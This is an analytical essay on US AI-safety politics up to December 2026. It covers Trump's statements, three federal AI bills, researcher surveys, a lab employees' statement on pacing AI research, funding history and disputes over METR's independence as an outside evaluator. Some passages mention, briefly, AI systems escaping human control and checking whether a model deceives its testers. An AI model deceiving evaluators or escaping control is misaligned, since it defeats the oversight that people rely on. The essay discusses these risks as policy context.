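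Trump also announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Hashim and Irwin report that at its first meeting, in October, it commissioned a study of the risks in cybersecurity, biological security and the control of AI models, and told an official to set up a system for reporting incidents. A government that regards loss of control as a hoax has no obvious reason to study it, so either Trump changed his mind or the post was a quick reply to critics and never settled policy.

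His later remarks fit both readings. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". By the end of November the party cue was much less clear than it had been in September, and a Republican who wanted to follow the president could justify either supporting or opposing a modest safety law.

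The opponent in the LessWrong thread could point to how quickly this happened. Insiders had sought outside audits of AI companies for years, and the companies promised them within a month of the most intense public attention the subject had ever received. Other causes are possible, including the Hugging Face incident and the approaching election, and the companies' leaders had themselves asked for some kind of restraint. Voluntary promises are also easy to break. But at least in its first months, the episode counts against Leicht's forecast that campaigners seeking wide attention would worsen the policy debate.

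### The bills of December 2026

Congress passed few laws on AI while the subject drew little attention and the partisan gap was small. In 2025 it passed a law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including those made with AI, by 409 votes to 2 in the House and without opposition in the Senate. It passed nothing on the danger of advanced systems, although Hawley and Blumenthal had shown that such a bill could attract sponsors from both parties. Agreement was evidently not enough when few members thought the matter urgent. This counts against ChristianKl's contrast between partisan issues that stall and technical ones that get dealt with.

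By 4 December there were three major proposals, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Party backing | Distinctive features |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
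| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Includes one Republican | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for harm their models cause unintentionally |

These go well beyond anything in Biden's order, and their backers are mostly Democrats, as the second prediction would suggest for a subject that had just become prominent. But people who cared "without really understanding", the cause given in that prediction, had little to do with it. Republicans first opposed a federal AI safety policy in 2023, when it came from a Democratic president. In 2026 Democrats saw a political opportunity because technology executives had allied themselves with Trump, and Trump called warnings from some of the field's best-informed people a hoax. Public concern gave politicians a reason to take up the issue, but leaders and donors decided which party would take which side. Some politicians,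 like Hawley, still refuse to take their party's side.

The first real test of the third prediction, that partisan issues are harder to legislate on, comes in 2027. Democrats and their allies held 47 Senate seats before the election, so a gain of seven would give them 54. To reach 60 votes, they would need six of the remaining 46 senators, or about one Republican in eight. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 67 votes to override him, which would take 13 Republicans, more than one in four. A bill that he regards as a Democratic attack has almost no chance of becoming law, however many voters support it.

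Shakeel Hashim of Transformer expects a bill on advanced AI to pass in the first months of the year and thinks Trump may sign it, according to Newsroom America. Newton is more worried by the precedent of social media. After 2016, members of both parties were angry with the platforms, but Congress never passed meaningful regulation, and judges and juries did most of the regulating. Democrats mainly wanted companies to remove more harmful material, while Republicans wanted them to remove less, so no single bill had majority support. Members who agree that AI companies need restraining could fail in the same way if one side is worried about jobs and electricity prices and the other about children and censorship.

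There are some signs of common ground. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, even though he co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The obvious bargain would give the industry the single national rulebook it wants in return for binding federal safety rules. None of the three December proposals offers this, since all would leave stronger state laws in force. Democrats who want six Republican votes may have to give up some of those laws, including ones their party passed when Congress would not act.

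## Effects on safety researchers

A partisan fight over AI could harm safety researchers even if it led to a good law. Other specialists might come to see AI safety as a political cause, and students, donors and officials might avoid it. But between 2022 and 2026, a major donor also went bankrupt, a new American president took office, and AI became far more capable. These events affected researchers too, so a setback that followed publicity was not necessarily caused by it.

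### Standing among technical people

Comparing AI specialists' opinions before and after the public alarm is the best way to find out whether it made them dismiss the risk. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, when many people still ignored the issue or regarded it as science fiction. One group was the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The 29 who replied gave, on average, an 8 per cent chance that machines with human-level ability would lead to an existential catastrophe. Researchers who thought the question silly were probably less likely to reply.

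The research group AI Impacts has since surveyed many more people who publish at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with the results of the last still to come as of October 2025. The second survey was in summer 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The third was in October 2023, after the open letter calling for a pause, Yudkowsky's TIME essay and the company heads' statement about extinction.

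| Year | Respondents | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | Want society to give AI safety research higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 70% |

If the alarm of 2023 had put researchers off, both measures should have fallen that year, but neither did. Nearly all of the rise in support for safety research came before public campaigners started, so they can't take much credit for it. Researchers also disagree widely about the danger. According to Kestin and Soares, the median answer to a differently worded question in 2023 was again 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent. A minority of researchers must therefore think the danger much greater than most of their colleagues do.

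Some specialists do reject the concern because of who voices it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the AI Impacts survey alongside effective altruism, and reports critics' complaint that effective altruism distracts from present harms. Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI's present harms, argued with the philosopher Émile Torres in 2024 that both the hopes and the fears about superhuman AI come from a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics. ChristianKl expected almost the reverse. Gebru distrusts the messengers because many of them are rich enthusiasts for technology, and keeping Greenpeace away would not have made them more acceptable to her.

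Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, compared belief in AI doom to an apocalyptic religion in 2023. But he also has technical objections, mainly that today's language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, and he would presumably hold them no matter who gave the warnings. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun, began warning the public that same year. Both said they changed their minds mainly because of what the new AI systems could do.

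### Illustration: how a boycott could hide a backlash

The survey results could have stayed level because disgusted sceptics stopped answering. Suppose that 40 per cent of respondents were worried in both 2022 and 2023. In 2022 worried and unworried researchers were equally likely to answer, but in 2023 the unworried answered only half as often. The true share of worried researchers in 2023, w, would then come from

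w ÷ (w + 0.5 × (1 − w)) = 0.4, which gives w = 0.25.

Concern would have fallen from 40 to 25 per cent without any change in the published figure. But a boycott on that scale would also have reduced the number of replies. About 17 per cent of the researchers invited in 2022 took part. If worried researchers kept answering at that rate and the others at half of it, the response rate in 2023 would have been

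0.25 × 17 + 0.75 × 8.5 = 10.6 per cent.

The actual rate was about 15 per cent, so a boycott this large is unlikely unless worried researchers became keener to answer at the same time. A smaller boycott is quite possible.

### The employees' statement of July 2026

ChristianKl most wanted to reach people who might one day build a powerful AI. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research might accelerate progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace that progress. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed.

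The web user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of names in *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatures. Of these, 533 came from employees of Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an estimate that the signers made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. These percentages do not measure how many employees disagree with the statement, because many of those who did not sign work in sales or administration, or may not have heard of it on its first day. The hundreds of signatures from Anthropic's competitors are better evidence that the concern has spread than Anthropic's own, which are the least surprising because its founders left OpenAI partly over safety.

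As Mowshowitz points out, the statement's vague wording about risks let people sign without agreeing on how large those risks are, so the list of signers is not a count of people who expect extinction. The signers also did not ask for a pause. Soares thought the wording was too soft, and objected in particular to introducing the request with the phrase "To realize AI's potential". Signing did not take much courage at Anthropic or OpenAI, because both companies endorsed the statement, but 267 people across the industry still signed anonymously.

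Events inside the industry seem to have influenced the signers more than public campaigns did. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, connects the statement with the Hugging Face incident and with fears about AI systems that design their own successors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likewise attributes the momentum to a summer of rapid and unsettling advances. Advocates played some part too. The radio station WDEZ reports that two non-profits supported the initiative, one of them Encode, the youth campaign that Leicht admires. Three years of protests and frightening videos evidently did not prevent a chief scientist from expressing concern.

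Specialists continued to warn about the risks after the burst of publicity in September. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported the estimate of a senior colleague of Jacob Coxon, whose resignation had set off the publicity. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

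Specialists are much less united about which danger matters most. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of risk, out of 24, that concerned them most for the years 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8 per cent, and 21.6 per cent chose dangerous capabilities. If the experts had spread their choices evenly, each risk would have received 12.5 per cent, so no risk stood out very far. Because the question stopped at 2030, an expert who expects AI to escape human control in 2035 would also have had no reason to choose that danger.

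### Recruitment and money

The number of safety researchers has grown quickly. In 2022 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI, roughly 300 of them on technical research. In 2025 Stephen McAleese, a LessWrong contributor, counted the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, 600 of them technical. The estimates used different methods, and some of the increase probably reflects more thorough counting. But campaigners took the issue to the public during those three years, and a serious collapse in recruitment would probably have been noticeable.

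Much of the growth was in policy and other non-technical work, which fits the idea that public attention created a demand for advice. Technical researchers may have joined for reasons other than the public warnings. ChatGPT made AI an obvious subject for ambitious students, and AI companies began hiring safety staff at very high salaries. Asking new researchers what first interested them would help separate these causes, although they may not remember accurately.

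The largest known loss of funding came from the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, not from outreach. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was effective altruism's second-largest donor, and in 2022 its charitable Future Fund committed more than $100 million to work on the long-term future, including AI safety. FTX went bankrupt that November, and Bankman-Fried was later convicted of fraud. Some organisations never received the money they had expected, and others had to consider returning what they had already received. The bankruptcy came four months before Yudkowsky's essay in TIME, so anyone who compared funding in early 2022 with funding in 2023 could easily blame publicity for a fall that the fraud had caused.

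Other funders replaced at least some of it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave the RAND Corporation $10.5 million for work on AI governance in 2023, and in early 2025 invited applications for $40 million in funding for technical safety research. Governments also became funders. In April 2023, a month after the open letter calling for a pause, Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which later became its AI Safety Institute. Its first head was Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just published an essay in the *Financial Times* urging companies to slow the race to "God-like AI". This is the clearest case of public alarm coinciding with new money and an influential post, though ministers also hoped to make Britain a leading centre for AI, and ChatGPT would have got their attention anyway.

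### Whether warnings helped to build the danger

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that the warnings backfired by attracting talent and money to AI companies. People who hear that superintelligence is possible and would be immensely powerful may decide to build it. The investor Peter Thiel, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, met a founder of DeepMind at one of the institute's events and became DeepMind's first investor. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to safety work, also invested early. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference in 2015 and co-founded OpenAI later that year. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, citing safety, and FTX invested $500 million in it.

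According to Landau-Taylor, safety advocates also recruited for these companies. From 2015 to 2022, the leaders of effective altruism invited heads of AI laboratories to speak and look for staff at their conferences. In 2013, Landau-Taylor had asked two leading advocates, one of them the head of MIRI, why raising awareness would help when it might speed up the research they feared. Both agreed that it might, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm.

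Sam Altman supported part of this account in 2023, when he wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in advanced AI, helped DeepMind get funded and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. But it is hard to say how much this sped up AI. DeepMind's founders already wanted to build general AI when they met Thiel, and safety advocates played no part in the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition that persuaded large companies to invest in neural networks. Without DeepMind and OpenAI, Google and its competitors might have reached the same point a few years later.

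The history is harder to reconcile with ChristianKl's position than with the case for a mass campaign. Thiel, Musk and the founders of the AI companies were the audience ChristianKl considered important. They heard about superintelligence at small events, in conversation and from difficult books, from people they could respect intellectually, rather than from a pamphlet for management consultants. They understood that AI might be dangerous and concluded that they should build it first, or more carefully than someone else would. ChristianKl had wanted them to learn that they were not clever enough to control it, but that part of the argument persuaded them least.

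Some of the people recruited in this way do work on safety. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run the training programme MATS, reported in 2025 that about 80 per cent of those who completed it before that year were still working on AI safety. But several of the main employers are AI companies. A safety team may make a company's next model both less dangerous and easier to sell, so Landau-Taylor could count some of Kidd's successes as failures.

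Landau-Taylor also predicted that the American government would organise AI research itself, most likely through the military, if advocates persuaded it that AI was too powerful to leave to private companies. By December 2026 officials had restricted the release of several models, but private companies were still building them.

### The renaming of the safety institutes

In 2025 the British and American governments both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI Safety Institutes. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on serious threats such as cyberattacks and the use of AI to help make weapons, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept Hogarth as its chair and gained a team working on criminal misuse. In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute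 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

Public campaigns about extinction do not seem to have caused either change. The American one followed a change of government, and the British one came days after Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Kyle and Lutnick were both reacting to quarrels about biased or censored chatbots. Landau-Taylor's history of the name helps explain this. People worried about extinction first used the term "AI safety", then switched to "AI alignment" when others applied the first term to misinformation and bias, but others took over the sec­ond term too. By 2025 many Republicans associated "safety" with rules about what a chatbot may say. This resembles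 the movement capture Leicht fears, although companies, academics and officials brought it about without a mass movement.

### Suspicion of effective altruists

American officials' suspicion of effective altruism began while a Democrat was president. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to fund AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. The following March, VentureBeat reported that some staff at the agency housing the American institute had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a safety researcher with ties to the movement. Christiano got the job. The critics objected to donors and personal connections, which came from the quiet work with officials that cautious advocates had preferred. The FTX scandal and the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in November 2023 had made these connections more embarrassing.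 At least one director with links to effective altruism took part in that attempt.

The online campaign of September 2026 concentrated on outside evaluators of AI, including METR. Johnston thinks this was probably because Dario Amodei had proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and had named METR as an example. In a post on X, Bass (2026) claimed that METR depended on donors whose wealth was mostly Anthropic stock, and that this stock had risen from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Bass added that the same donors paid for journalism about the dangers of AI, and concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll".

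That conclusion goes too far. METR has said it takes no money from leading AI companies, and Bass did not identify any evaluation that it had softened or exaggerated. But having a donor with billions of dollars in a company's stock is a conflict of interest that a bank's auditor would have to take seriously. Curi (2026) reported closer ties in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. An outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident was married to Christiano, who had since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, though METR said he did so after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

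People can doubt METR's independence without thinking that AI is harmless. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR was not a meaningful check, because it had too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and because Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that it shared a research centre with some employees of AI companies. Leicht had expected opponents to blame experts for protesters' mistakes, but METR's critics said little about protesters and objected to its donors, its offices and its staff's marriages.

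### What METR and similar groups did next

METR gained access after the attacks. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results. Anthropic was also using SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, another safety organisation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

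METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows both the value and the limits of the new access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, and could reveal whether Anthropic had removed anything important. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help competitors. Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, so its reputation for independence matters more than if they could check the evidence. This supports Gyges's point about authority better than Bass's claim about money.

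Public attention probably helped METR get this access, since Amodei and Altman made their promises within days of Coxon's resignation. But Anthropic had already worked with METR on several reviews over the previous year. The same weeks of publicity also brought the attacks, so outreach may have damaged METR's reputation while increasing demand for its work.

Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Even so, the companies in the accord have promised to hire outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company will aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance by the end of January, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

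A company that wants to avoid a quarrel with the White House could hire a general consultancy with no history in effective altruism, but it might get a less demanding audit. The head of AI at one such firm, Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations concentrate on performance and leave out important questions, such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Most people who know how to check whether a model is deceiving its testers learned to do so at AI companies or at organisations like METR. Excluding everyone with a former colleague, spouse or donor in that small community would disqualify most of these specialists.
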